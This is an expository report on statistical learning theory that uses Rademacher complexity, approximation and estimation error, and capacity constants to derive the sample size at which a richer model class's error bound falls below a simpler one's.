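# Rademacher-complexity bounds and the sample size at which a richer model overtakes a simpler one

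## Why the better model can change as data grow

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. When an analyst fits a simple model and a more flexible one to the same dataset as it grows from twenty examples to twenty thousand, the simple model often predicts better at the start and the flexible one at the end. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace research on such reversals, under the name "scissor effect", back to the 1970s. They also note that benchmarks with a single score per method hide the effect, because the ranking of the methods can depend on the sample size. What determines the sample size at which the ranking flips, and how much of this can theory predict?

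### Risk, training error and learning curves

In a small example, inputs x are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each output is y = x + x²/2 plus random noise with variance 0.04. The analyst does not know this rule and sees only n training examples, drawn independently in this way. The candidate models are a straight line and a polynomial of degree at most nine, which can bend in many places.

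The loss is the penalty for a single prediction, here the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *risk* R(f) of a function f is its average loss on new data from the source, and its *training error* Rₙ(f) is its average loss on the n training examples. A *model class* is the set of all functions a model can represent. The straight lines form the class F1, and the polynomials of degree at most nine form F2. Every straight line is such a polynomial, so F1 lies inside F2 and the two classes are *nested*. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the function in the class with the lowest training error. Vapnik notes in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM.

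With ten training points, ERM over F2 gives a curve that passes through every point, so its training error is zero, while ERM over F1 gives a line that misses most of them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) uses much the same picture to show that the points alone are not enough to determine which function has the lower risk, since either could be the truth and the other would then be far off. In this example the polynomial has mostly fitted noise, and it can swing far from the true rule between the points. With ten thousand points, the fitted polynomial is close to the true rule across the whole input range, but the line is still wrong by a fixed amount because it cannot bend.

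A *learning curve* plots error on new data against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog define it using the expected risk, an average over all training sets of size n, because a single unlucky sample can give a result far from the typical one. Neural-network papers often use the same term for a plot of error against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. The scissor effect is a crossing of two learning curves.

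### Approximation error and estimation error

Let b be the best possible predictor of any kind, g the function in the class with the lowest risk, and fₙ the function that ERM returns on n examples. In the example, b(x) = x + x²/2. Its risk is 0.04, the variance of the noise, and no predictor can do better. The *excess risk* of the learned function is R(fₙ) − R(b). Adding and subtracting R(g) splits it in two:

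R(fₙ) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(fₙ) − R(g)]

excess risk = approximation error + estimation error

Neither bracket can be negative, because no function has lower risk than b, and no function in the class, including fₙ, has lower risk than g. The *approximation error* does not depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it. For the straight lines, it is the excess risk of the best line, y = x + 1/6. This equals the variance of x²/2, which is 1/45, or about 0.022. For the polynomials, it is zero because F2 contains b.

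The *estimation error* is random because it depends on which examples were drawn, so the learning curve depends on its average over training sets. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the split in this averaged form and add a further term, the optimisation error, for algorithms that stop before they reach the lowest training error. This term is zero under exact ERM.

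Now write a1 and a2 for the approximation errors of F1 and F2, and e1(n) and e2(n) for their average estimation errors. The risk of the best possible predictor is common to both models and cancels, which leaves

expected risk with F1 − expected risk with F2 = (a1 − a2) − (e2(n) − e1(n)).

The difference a1 − a2 is the *approximation gap*, Δ. The richer class predicts better on average exactly when Δ exceeds its extra estimation error. Since Δ does not change with n, the richer class eventually predicts better for any positive Δ, however small, if both estimation errors shrink to zero. If Δ is zero, as it would be if the true rule were a straight line, more data bring the two curves together, but the richer class has no approximation advantage to offset its extra estimation error.

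### What a larger class costs

For nested classes, the approximation error never increases as the class grows. The best function in F1 also belongs to F2, so the best function in F2 has a risk no higher than the best in F1, and a2 ≤ a1. This holds for every data source and every loss.

Estimation error usually rises with the size of the class because a larger class gives the learner more chances to select a bad rule that happens to fit the data. The simplest case goes back to early work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which Gammerman and Vovk (2015) recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*. A learner has N candidate rules for a yes-or-no question, one of which is always right, and returns some rule with no training errors. Any given rule with a true error rate above κ gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − κ)ⁿ. The probability that at least one such rule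 does so is therefore at most N(1 − κ)ⁿ, which is below η when n ≥ (ln N − ln η)/κ. For an error rate of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, 100 examples are enough with a thousand rules, and 169 with a million.

Colleagues objected to the factor N at the time, arguing that a probability statement true of every rule must be true of the one the learner picked. Chervonenkis answered that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but that the odds change for someone met at a clinic, and that looking for the best rule "is like a trip to a venereal clinic". A rule chosen for doing best on the training data is no longer a random rule, and the more rules it was chosen from, the weaker the evidence from its good score.

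The sample sizes 100 and 169 are only sufficient, though, and the estimation error can fall when a class grows. Suppose 60% of cases are positive, some visible feature determines the answer, and the small class contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no". In about a quarter of samples of eleven examples, most cases are negative, so ERM returns the worse rule. The estimation error averages about 0.05. If the class also contains the correct rule, ERM finds it unless all eleven examples have the same answer, and the average estimation error drops below 0.002. Rosasco notes in *Learning bounds for ERM*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that in practice the estimation error often doesn't blow up as the bound predicts when one relaxes the penalty that keeps a model simple.

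Error does not always fall steadily as n grows. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for 28 learning algorithms on 265 classification datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose somewhere with more data or that the gains did not steadily diminish. These curves were concentrated in particular algorithms, with estimated rates of 1.5% for decision trees and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. Two learning curves can cross more than once, so a single crossing cannot be assumed without checking each case.

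### Bias, variance and the generalisation gap

Many accounts treat approximation and estimation error as other names for bias and variance. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf do so, and the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) splits the error at the best predictor in the class and labels the parts "Bias" and "Variance". The thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls the two pairs qualitatively similar but not identical. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) works out exactly how they differ.

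The bias-variance decomposition uses a learning procedure's average prediction at each input over all possible training sets of size n. Under squared loss, the bias is the mean squared distance from this averaged model to the best possible predictor, and the variance is the scatter of the individual models around the average. Neither definition involves the best function in the class. Brown and Ali prove that the bias equals the approximation error plus a correction, which is the risk of the averaged model minus the risk of the best function in the class.

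That correction can be negative, because an average of functions from a class need not belong to the class. They illustrate this with regression stumps, functions with a single step. One stump jumps from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6, another from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. The average of the two has two steps, so it is not a stump, and it fits the data better than any stump can. In their experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six while the approximation error stayed positive. An analyst who measured the biases of two models and used the difference as Δ could therefore get the wrong gap and the wrong crossing point.

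Brown and Ali argue that the approximation-estimation and bias-variance decompositions coincide for ordinary least squares, since the method is unbiased. This holds exactly when the true relation is linear, but generally only approximately when the relation is nonlinear and the inputs are random. The approximation-estimation decomposition applies to any loss, whereas the usual bias-variance formula fails for a classifier's plain error rate. Bias and variance also need not trade off. Measurements on fully connected neural networks have shown both falling as the networks get wider.

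The *generalisation gap* is the risk of the learned function minus its training error. A small gap means that the training error is a good estimate of the risk, but both may be high. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe an example in which the correct label is +1 for every input and noise flips one label in ten. The rule "always +1" has a risk of 0.1, the lowest possible, and the rule "always −1" has a risk of 0.9. Both have an average gap of zero, because neither depends on the data. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a training error of zero and a risk of about 0.18, so it has by far the largest gap of the three but predicts much better than "always −1".

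On average, the estimation error is at most the gap, so a bound on the average gap also bounds the average estimation error. Rosasco's slides derive this for ERM with a penalty. Without the penalty, it follows because ERM returns a function fₙ whose training error is no higher than that of g, and the average training error of g is R(g), since g does not depend on the sample. So the average of R(fₙ) − R(g) is at most the average of R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ).

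### Where the idea comes from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1968), in *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events*, gave conditions for what learning theorists now call *uniform convergence*, which means that training error is close to risk for every function in a class at once. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, credits this concept with separating arguments about learning into the approximation properties of the model, the estimation properties of the learning principle and the computation. Petersen and Zech (2025) still organise their textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, around approximation, optimisation and statistical error.

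In a 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis called their measure of a class's richness "capacity" and introduced structural risk minimisation, a procedure for choosing among nested classes. As Vapnik later described it, the procedure minimises the training error within each class, adds a confidence term that grows with capacity and shrinks with the sample size n, and keeps the class with the smallest sum. When n is large relative to capacity, the confidence term is negligible and the training error alone is a fair guide to error on new data. When n is small, even a training error of zero guarantees little. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, describe the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data.

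Vapnik reports a test on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test digits. A five-layer neural network trained by plain ERM misclassified 5.1% of the test digits. The same architecture misclassified 4.1% when trained with a form of weight decay, which favours functions with small weights and so lowers the capacity. This modest gain of about twenty digits came from restricting the class, with no extra data.

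The rest of this report bounds estimation error using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can match random signs. It then derives the sample size at which the bounds for two classes cross, compares that size with exact calculations and measured learning curves, and examines when the bounds are too loose to be informative.

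## Rademacher complexity and the bound it gives

Under ERM, the average estimation error is at most the average gap between the learned function's risk and its training error. That gap is hard to bound directly because the learner chose the function for its low error on the same sample. Uniform convergence avoids this problem by bounding the gap for every function in the class at once, including the learned one. Rademacher complexity gives such a bound, and its value depends on both the data source and the model class.

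Random signs were first used as a device in proofs. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, lists uses from the early 1980s in the theory of empirical processes, which studies how far sample averages differ from true averages across a class of functions. Koltchinskii proposed computing the random-sign quantity from the training sample and using it as the penalty in structural risk minimisation. In *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008) used it to bound the risk of functions that fit the training data perfectly. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, then proved general risk bounds from it and gave rules for working out the complexity of a large class from that of simpler ones.

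### Matching random signs

Take a sample S of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a class F of real-valued functions. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each input and writes σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. The tosses have nothing to do with the data. For any function f, the average

(1/n)(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))

measures how well the values of f line up with the signs. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of F on S is the highest such score in the class, averaged over all the ways the coins can fall:

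Radₛ(F) = average over σ of [max over f in F of (1/n)(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))].

If no function attains the maximum, the least upper bound replaces it. The *Rademacher complexity* Radₙ(F) is the average of Radₛ(F) over all samples of size n from the data source.

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because its score averages to zero over the random signs. The class of all functions that take values +1 and −1 has complexity 1 on any sample of distinct inputs, however large, because some function in it always matches the signs exactly.

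For functions with values +1 and −1, the score equals 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which f disagrees with the sign. The complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest training error that the class can reach on random labels, averaged over those labels. Koltchinskii also observed that computing it amounts to running ERM on a randomly relabelled sample. A reasonable class should separate positive from negative examples when the labels are right but not when they are random, so a high value is a sign that the class is too large.

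Bartlett and Mendelson divide the sum by n/2 instead of n and take its absolute value, so their complexity is at least twice the one defined here. The difference matters only when comparing constants.

### Two points on a line

The definition is easy to work through by hand for two inputs x₁ < x₂ and three nested classes. The first class contains only the constant functions "always +1" and "always −1". The second adds thresholds that give −1 to the left of some cut-off and +1 to the right. The largest also includes thresholds that give +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The coins can fall in four equally likely ways, and each cell of the table gives the best score in a class for one of these outcomes.

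| Signs on x₁, x₂ | Constants | Thresholds in one direction | Thresholds in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −, − | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

A constant function matches both signs when they agree. When they differ, it matches one and misses the other, which gives a score of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A one-directional threshold with its cut-off between the points also reproduces the pattern −, +. No function in that class reproduces +, −, so a constant function is still the best choice for that pattern. If the class allows thresholds in both directions, it can reproduce every pattern.

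The complexity rises from class to class because a maximum over a set cannot get smaller when the set grows. This is the first rule Bartlett and Mendelson list, and it holds for all nested classes. In the two-model comparison, the complexity of F2 is therefore never below that of F1.

Two points are too few to separate the classes well. With 100 points, the constants have complexity 0.080 and the one-directional thresholds 0.150. With 10,000 points, the values are 0.008 and 0.016. For the constants, the score is the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, divided by n. That difference is typically about 0.8√n, so the complexity is about 0.8/√n. For the thresholds it is about 1.6/√n, which is twice as large but shrinks at the same rate.

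### Random targets and economic models

*Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (Ellis and Neff, 2026) extends the random-label reading to functions with any values between −1 and 1. It starts from *restrictiveness*, a measure that economists use to judge whether a theory fits well because it is right or because it would fit almost anything. Restrictiveness is the average distance between synthetic data and the closest prediction that the theory allows, divided by the same average for a baseline model. Ellis and Neff use random +1 and −1 targets as the synthetic data and define the distance as 1 minus the score above. They prove that, for a sample of distinct inputs, the empirical Rademacher complexity equals 1 minus the average distance from a random target to the nearest function in the class.

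The two-point table confirms this. One-directional thresholds have distance 0 from three of the four targets and distance 1 from the fourth, so the average distance is 1/4 and the complexity is 3/4. Ellis and Neff call this average an approximation error, but it differs from a1 and a2, which compare the best function in a class with the best possible predictor for the actual data source. The average distance is measured to targets that contain no pattern.

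They also point to a limitation. For every class of ±1-valued functions that cannot reproduce all patterns on large samples, the complexity goes to zero as n grows. Their example compares two theories of choice under uncertainty. Expected utility theory rules out the ambiguity-averse choices that people make in the Ellsberg paradox, and Choquet expected utility, an extension of it, allows them. In the binary-choice setting they consider, both theories have a limiting complexity of zero, so the limit does not distinguish the flexible theory from the strict one. This does not affect a crossover calculation, which compares complexities at a finite n, where the two theories can still differ.

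### Standard estimates

Exact values like those for thresholds are rare, and most applications rely on upper estimates.

**Finite classes.** If F contains N functions with values +1 and −1, then

Radₛ(F) ≤ √(2 ln N / n).

This is Massart's lemma. For one function, the score is an average of n independent fair signs, so it behaves much like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n. The question is how large the best of N such scores gets. Let M be that maximum and t any positive number. The average of exp(tM) is at most the sum, over all N functions, of the average of exp(t × score), and each of these averages is at most exp(t²/(2n)). Since exp(t × average of M) is no larger than the average of exp(tM), taking logarithms gives

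average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/(2n),

and the choice t = √(2n ln N) makes the right-hand side equal to √(2 ln N / n). With n = 10,000, a thousand functions give 0.037 and a million give 0.053. Multiplying the number of functions by a thousand raises the estimate by only 41%.

Rademacher complexity can be bounded even for infinite classes because it depends only on the functions' values on the sample. *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity* (Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, works this out for the indicator functions of intervals on a line. There are infinitely many intervals, but moving an endpoint between two neighbouring data points changes no function values on the sample, so n points allow only about n²/2 distinct patterns. The complexity is therefore at most of order √(ln n / n). One-directional thresholds produce n + 1 patterns, and for n =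 100 Massart's lemma gives a bound of 0.30, twice the exact value of 0.150. The bound is loose because the lemma does not use the overlap between patterns. Neighbouring thresholds disagree at only one point, so their scores are almost the same.

The **VC dimension** d of a class of two-valued functions, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points on which the class produces all 2ᵈ patterns. It is 1 for thresholds in one direction and 2 for thresholds in both directions, since no threshold produces +, −, + on three ordered points. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns on n ≥ d points, where e ≈ 2.718. Massart's lemma then bounds the Rademacher complexity by √(2d ln(en/d) / n).

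The logarithm comes from the same neglect of overlap, and a finer argument removes it. David Haussler showed that, for any ε, about (c/ε)ᵈ representative functions are enough for every function in the class to disagree with one of them on at most a fraction ε of the sample. Here c is a constant, so the number of representatives needed does not depend on the sample size. Richard Dudley's method of *chaining* reaches each function in steps, through finer and finer sets of representatives. Each finer set has more members, which raises the logarithm in Massart's lemma, but the steps between neighbouring representatives shrink faster, so the contributions add up to a fixed multiple of √(d/n). Bartlett and Mendelson use these two results to prove the estimate for Gaussian complexity, which replaces the coin tosses with draws from a normal distribution and bounds Rademacher complexity up to a constant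 factor. Their d is the VC dimension on the sample actually drawn, which can be smaller than that of the whole class.

**Linear functions.** Let F contain the functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B, and let every input have length at most X. Then

Radₛ(F) ≤ BX/√n.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give the short proof in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The score of w is its inner product with the vector v = (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n. The best w of length B points in the direction of v, so its score is B times the length of v. The squared length of the sum σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ expands into terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The terms with i ≠ j average to zero because the signs are independent, and the others add up to at most nX². The average squared length is therefore at most nX², so the average length is at most X√n, the distance that a random walk covers in n steps of length X. Dividing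 by n and multiplying by B gives the result.

The number of input coordinates does not appear in this estimate, so a linear model with a million coordinates can have the same complexity bound as one with ten if B and X are the same. The corresponding result in Bartlett and Mendelson replaces X with the root mean square length of the inputs, so a few very long inputs raise the bound only a little.

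The bound on risk depends on the complexity of the losses rather than that of the predictions. The *loss class* ℓ∘F contains, for each f in F, the function that maps an example (x, y) to the loss of f on it. If predictions and labels are both +1 or −1 and the loss counts errors, the loss is (1 − y f(x))/2. The constant 1/2 averages to zero over the random signs, and multiplying a random sign by −y gives another random sign, so the loss class has exactly half the complexity of F.

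For other losses, the *contraction lemma*, which Bandeira and colleagues attribute to Michel Talagrand, does the job. If the loss never changes by more than L when the prediction changes by 1, then

Radₛ(ℓ∘F) ≤ L × Radₛ(F).

The case of a single data point shows the idea. Let φ be the loss as a function of the prediction, with L = 1. The sign is + or − with equal probability, so the complexity after applying φ is half the largest value of φ(f(x)) − φ(g(x)) over all pairs f, g in the class. Because L = 1, this difference is at most the distance between f(x) and g(x). Since f and g can swap places, half the largest such distance is the complexity without φ. The full proof removes the loss from one data point at a time while holding the signs of the others fixed. Bartlett and Mendelson's version has 2L in place of L because their definition of the complexity includes an absolute value.

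The hinge loss of support vector machines and the logistic loss both have L = 1. For squared loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, L = 2. To bound the error rate of a linear classifier, Bandeira and colleagues use the ramp loss. It is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 as the margin of a correct prediction rises to γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins, so L = 1/γ.

All these estimates have the same form. The *capacity constant* C of a class is the number for which Radₙ(ℓ∘F) ≤ C/√n.

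| Class and loss | Capacity constant C | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N classifiers, error rate | √(ln N / 2) | 1.9 for N = 1,000 |
| VC dimension d, error rate | a fixed multiple of √d | doubles when d quadruples |
| Linear functions, ramp loss with margin γ | BX/γ | 10 for B = X = 1, γ = 0.1 |

### Proving the bound

Bandeira and colleagues motivate the link between random signs and error on new data with a thought experiment. An analyst randomly splits a dataset of n examples into two halves, one for training and one for testing, and compares a fixed function's error on each. If the examples in one half get the sign + and those in the other get the sign −, the difference between the two errors is 2/n times the sum of the signed losses. So if some function in a class has a large sum of losses under random signs, its error is much lower on one half of the data than on the other.

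The theorem makes this precise. Let all losses lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be a failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every function f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘F) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Bandeira and colleagues state the result for a "hypothesis class", but the functions in their proof are losses, so the complexity in the middle term is that of the loss class. The proof concerns one quantity,

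D(S) = max over f in F of [R(f) − Rₙ(f)],

which is the largest amount by which a training error in the class falls short of the risk on the sample S.

*Concentration.* The training error is an average of n losses between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes the training error of every function by at most 1/n. The maximum D(S) therefore also changes by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, if a quantity depends on n independent inputs and changing any one of them changes it by at most 1/n, it exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which is the last term of the theorem. So with probability at least 1 − δ, D(S) is at most its average plus this term. The next step is to bound that average.

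*The ghost sample.* The risk R(f) involves the unknown data source, which makes it awkward to handle. Suppose there were a second sample S′ of n fresh examples from the same source, and let R′ₙ(f) be the error of f on it. The average of R′ₙ(f) over all such samples is R(f), so

D(S) = max over f of [average over S′ of (R′ₙ(f) − Rₙ(f))].

Choosing f separately for each S′ can only give a larger result than choosing one f for all of them. Moving the maximum inside the average thus gives an upper bound:

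average of D(S) ≤ average over S and S′ of [max over f of (R′ₙ(f) − Rₙ(f))].

Nobody ever collects S′, and statisticians call it a *ghost sample*. It has replaced the risk with an ordinary average over n examples.

*Random signs.* Write zᵢ and z′ᵢ for the i-th examples in S and S′. The difference R′ₙ(f) − Rₙ(f) is the average over i of (loss of f on z′ᵢ) − (loss of f on zᵢ). Both examples are independent draws from the same source, so exchanging them leaves the average on the right unchanged. The exchange does, however, flip the sign of the i-th difference. A coin toss σᵢ can therefore decide for each i whether to make the exchange, again without changing the average, and the expression inside the maximum becomes

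(1/n) × sum over i of σᵢ × [(loss of f on z′ᵢ) − (loss of f on zᵢ)].

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so this is at most the sum of two parts, one for S′ with signs σᵢ and one for S with signs −σᵢ. Flipping a fair random sign doesn't change its distribution, so each part averages to Radₙ(ℓ∘F). The two together give the factor 2, which completes the proof.

The expected complexity depends on the unknown source, but we can estimate it from the sample. Changing one example also moves the empirical complexity by at most 1/n, so by using McDiarmid's inequality a second time we can replace Radₙ(ℓ∘F) with Radₛ(ℓ∘F) in the bound, and the last term becomes 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). Bartlett and Mendelson also show that a single draw of the signs usually gives a good estimate, although finding the best function for those signs can be a hard optimisation problem.

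### What follows for empirical risk minimisation

The bound on estimation error needs only the last two steps. Let fₙ be the function that ERM returns and g the best function in the class. Then

average of R(fₙ) − R(g) ≤ average of R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ) ≤ average of D(S) ≤ 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘F) ≤ 2C/√n.

The first inequality is the earlier one relating estimation error to the gap. The second holds because fₙ belongs to the class, so its gap is at most the largest gap in the class. McDiarmid's inequality is not needed, because the statement is about an average over samples.

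For the linear classifiers with C = 10 and a sample of n = 10,000, the bound is 2 × 10/100 = 0.20, so on average the learned function's ramp loss is at most 0.20 above the best in the class. The theorem for a single sample adds a confidence term, which is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012, at δ = 0.05. Lowering the failure probability δ to 0.001 raises this term only to 0.019, so capacity accounts for nearly all of the bound. With the empirical complexity, the corresponding term at δ = 0.05 is 0.041, still well below 0.20.

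To halve the 0.20, the learner needs four times as much data, or 40,000 examples, because the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n. This is called the *slow rate*. A class with C = 5 would reach 0.10 with the original 10,000 examples.

### How accurate the bound is

The factor 2 and the maximum over the whole class may look wasteful, but a matching inequality runs the other way. Let W be the average, over samples, of the largest absolute difference between risk and training error in the class, and let K be the complexity of the loss class with an absolute value around the sum. Koltchinskii gives

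K/2 − 1/(2√n) ≤ W ≤ 2K.

The lower limit also comes from the random split. The signs divide the sample into two groups, and a function with a high score has very different average losses on them, so at least one of these averages must be far from the function's risk. If the average losses of every function in the class were close to its risk, none could match random signs well. The correction 1/(2√n) is needed because the two groups are rarely equal in size, so even a function with constant loss gets some score.

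With K = 0.10 and n = 10,000, the average worst deviation lies between 0.045 and 0.20. Rademacher complexity therefore estimates the average worst deviation to within a modest factor, at least when it is well above 1/√n. For small classes, the lower limit can be negative and therefore uninformative.

The factor 2 is exactly right in one extreme case. Daskalakis and colleagues consider all functions from the interval [0, 1] to itself. For any sample, these include the function that is 1 on the sample points and 0 elsewhere, which has an average of 1 on the sample but a true average of 0 under a uniform source. If the functions are losses, the harmful case is the reverse function, which is 0 on the sample points and 1 elsewhere, so its training error is 0 and its risk is 1. The function that best matches random signs is 1 where the sign is + and 0 where it is −. Its score is the fraction of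 + signs, which averages 1/2 for every n. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the worst gap for any amount of data.

Most of the looseness arises elsewhere, because the function that ERM returns is usually not the one with the worst deviation. Suppose the class again contains only "always +1" and "always −1", and 90% of labels are +1 whatever the input. With 100 examples, the loss class has complexity 0.040, so the bound on the average estimation error is 0.080. The average of D(S) is smaller, about 0.024, because labels this predictable fluctuate less than fair coins. But the true estimation error is practically zero, because ERM picks "always +1" unless most of the 100 labels are −1, which almost never happens. In about half the samples, the function with the largest gap is "always −1", whose training error is below its true error but still close to 0.9. ERM would not pick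 it, but D(S) still includes its gap because D(S) is a maximum over the whole class.

Richer classes contain many more functions whose training errors are misleading but which ERM would never choose. Koltchinskii and Panchenko observed that bounds based on the complexity of the whole class don't capture the faster rate that holds when some function in the class makes no errors. They instead measured the complexity of only the functions close to the best one, which leads to the *fast rate*, an estimation error that shrinks like 1/n.

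The bound also improves on older penalties based on VC dimension. Those penalties hold for every data source, so they must allow for the least favourable one. Koltchinskii describes them as conservative upper bounds on the Rademacher penalty and warns that they can require "prohibitively large sample sizes".

### The sample size for uniform convergence

For the least favourable source, the order √(d/n) is the best possible. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, put the question as a sample size: how many examples bring every training error in the class within ε of its risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source? For two-valued functions, the original argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a number of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed the factor ln(1/ε), which leaves

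n of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

and no method can do better in the worst case. At a fixed ε, and once d is large compared with ln(1/δ), a class with ten times the VC dimension needs about ten times as many examples. Solving for ε gives √(d/n) again, with the hidden constant still unspecified.

For losses that take more than two values, such as the squared loss, the theory remained incomplete until October 2026. The analogue of VC dimension for these losses is the *fat-shattering dimension* at a scale γ. It is the largest number of points, each with its own reference level, such that for every way of labelling the points "high" or "low", some function in the class lies at least γ/2 above the level at the high points and at least γ/2 below it at the low points. Because this dimension ignores differences smaller than γ, it cannot in general guarantee an error below γ, so the natural target is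 γ + ε. Earlier results either gave an error of Cγ + ε for some C greater than 1, or reached γ + ε with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. Alon and colleagues proved that (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor, are enough for γ + ε, where d is now the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. They also proved that no bound based on d alone can improve on this in general.

Knowing more about a particular class, such as the linear functions, can still help a great deal. With weights of length B and inputs of length X, their fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most of order (BX/γ)². To guarantee a total error τ from one scale, setting γ and ε both to τ/2 requires a sample of order (BX)²/τ⁴. Because the Rademacher estimate 2BX/√n covers all scales at once, it brings the average worst deviation down to τ with n = 4(BX)²/τ². For BX = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is 400 examples,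 compared with a multiple of 10,000 from the single-scale result.

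## The sample size at which the two bounds cross

ERM over a class with capacity constant C has an average estimation error of at most 2C/√n. Adding the approximation error turns this into an upper bound on the average excess risk, so the two classes have the bounds

F1: a1 + 2C1/√n

F2: a2 + 2C2/√n.

As n grows, each curve falls towards the approximation error of its class. In the usual case, the richer class has the smaller approximation error (Δ > 0) and the larger capacity constant (C2 > C1). Its bound then starts higher and ends lower, and the two curves meet exactly once.

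### Solving for the crossing

Setting the two bounds equal and collecting terms gives

Δ = 2(C2 − C1)/√n.

The right-hand side is the extra estimation error that the bounds allow the richer class. It shrinks as n grows and equals the approximation gap at

n* = (2(C2 − C1)/Δ)².

With C1 = 1, C2 = 4 and Δ = 0.05, √n* = 6/0.05 = 120, so n* = 14,400. In the table, a1 = 0.05 and a2 = 0, which gives the same gap.

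| n | Bound for F1 | Bound for F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 14,400 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 25,600 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 57,600 | 0.058 | 0.033 |

The crossing point n* depends on the capacity constants only through their difference. The richer class's term 2C2/√n is the simpler class's term 2C1/√n plus an extra 2(C2 − C1)/√n, and the bounds cross where this extra part equals Δ. Constants of 11 and 14 therefore give the same n* as 1 and 4, but the bounds meet at 0.233 instead of 0.067.

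The square comes from the slow 1/√n rate. Halving the extra term takes four times as much data, so halving Δ to 0.025 moves the crossing from 14,400 to 57,600 examples. Doubling the capacity gap from 3 to 6 has the same effect.

These bounds hold on average over training sets. For a single training set, the bound on excess risk holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). The added term allows for both an unusually large worst-case gap D(S) and an unlucky training error for the best function in the class. It depends on n and δ but not on the class, so if both classes use the same δ, it does not move the crossing. At δ = 0.05 and n = 14,400, it raises both bounds by 0.023. Structural risk minimisation over many classes often assigns richer classes a smaller share of the total failure probability, which does move the crossing. If F1 gets 0.025 and F2 gets 0.0125, the crossing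 moves to about 15,500.

### How errors in the inputs change the answer

Because n* is the square of a ratio, it magnifies errors in the inputs. If Δ is 10% smaller than assumed, n* is 23% larger. An error in C2 matters more when the two constants are close relative to their size. Raising C2 by 10% moves the crossing from 14,400 to about 18,500 if the constants are 1 and 4, but to about 31,000 if they are 11 and 14.

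Δ and the capacity constants are both hard to determine. The theory bounds only estimation error, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses, so Δ has to be obtained another way. The capacity constants are usually upper estimates whose size depends on the proof.

For classifiers of VC dimension d, for example, C is a fixed multiple of √d. Taking C = √d, dimensions of 10 and 1,000 with Δ = 0.05 give

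n* = 4(√1000 − √10)²/0.05² = 4 × 810/0.0025 ≈ 1.3 million.

The choice C = √d is a simplification, because nobody knows the best multiple. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, write that calculating the best upper constant exactly seems beyond current methods. They did find the exact constant for the lower bound. For any class of VC dimension d and any learning algorithm, some data source makes the average estimation error at least about 0.17√(d/n) once n is large compared with d. For the class of all labellings of d points, ERM attains this value in the limit. If both estimation errors were 0.17√(d/n) instead of 2√(d/n), the crossing would fall from 1.3 million examples to about 9,400.

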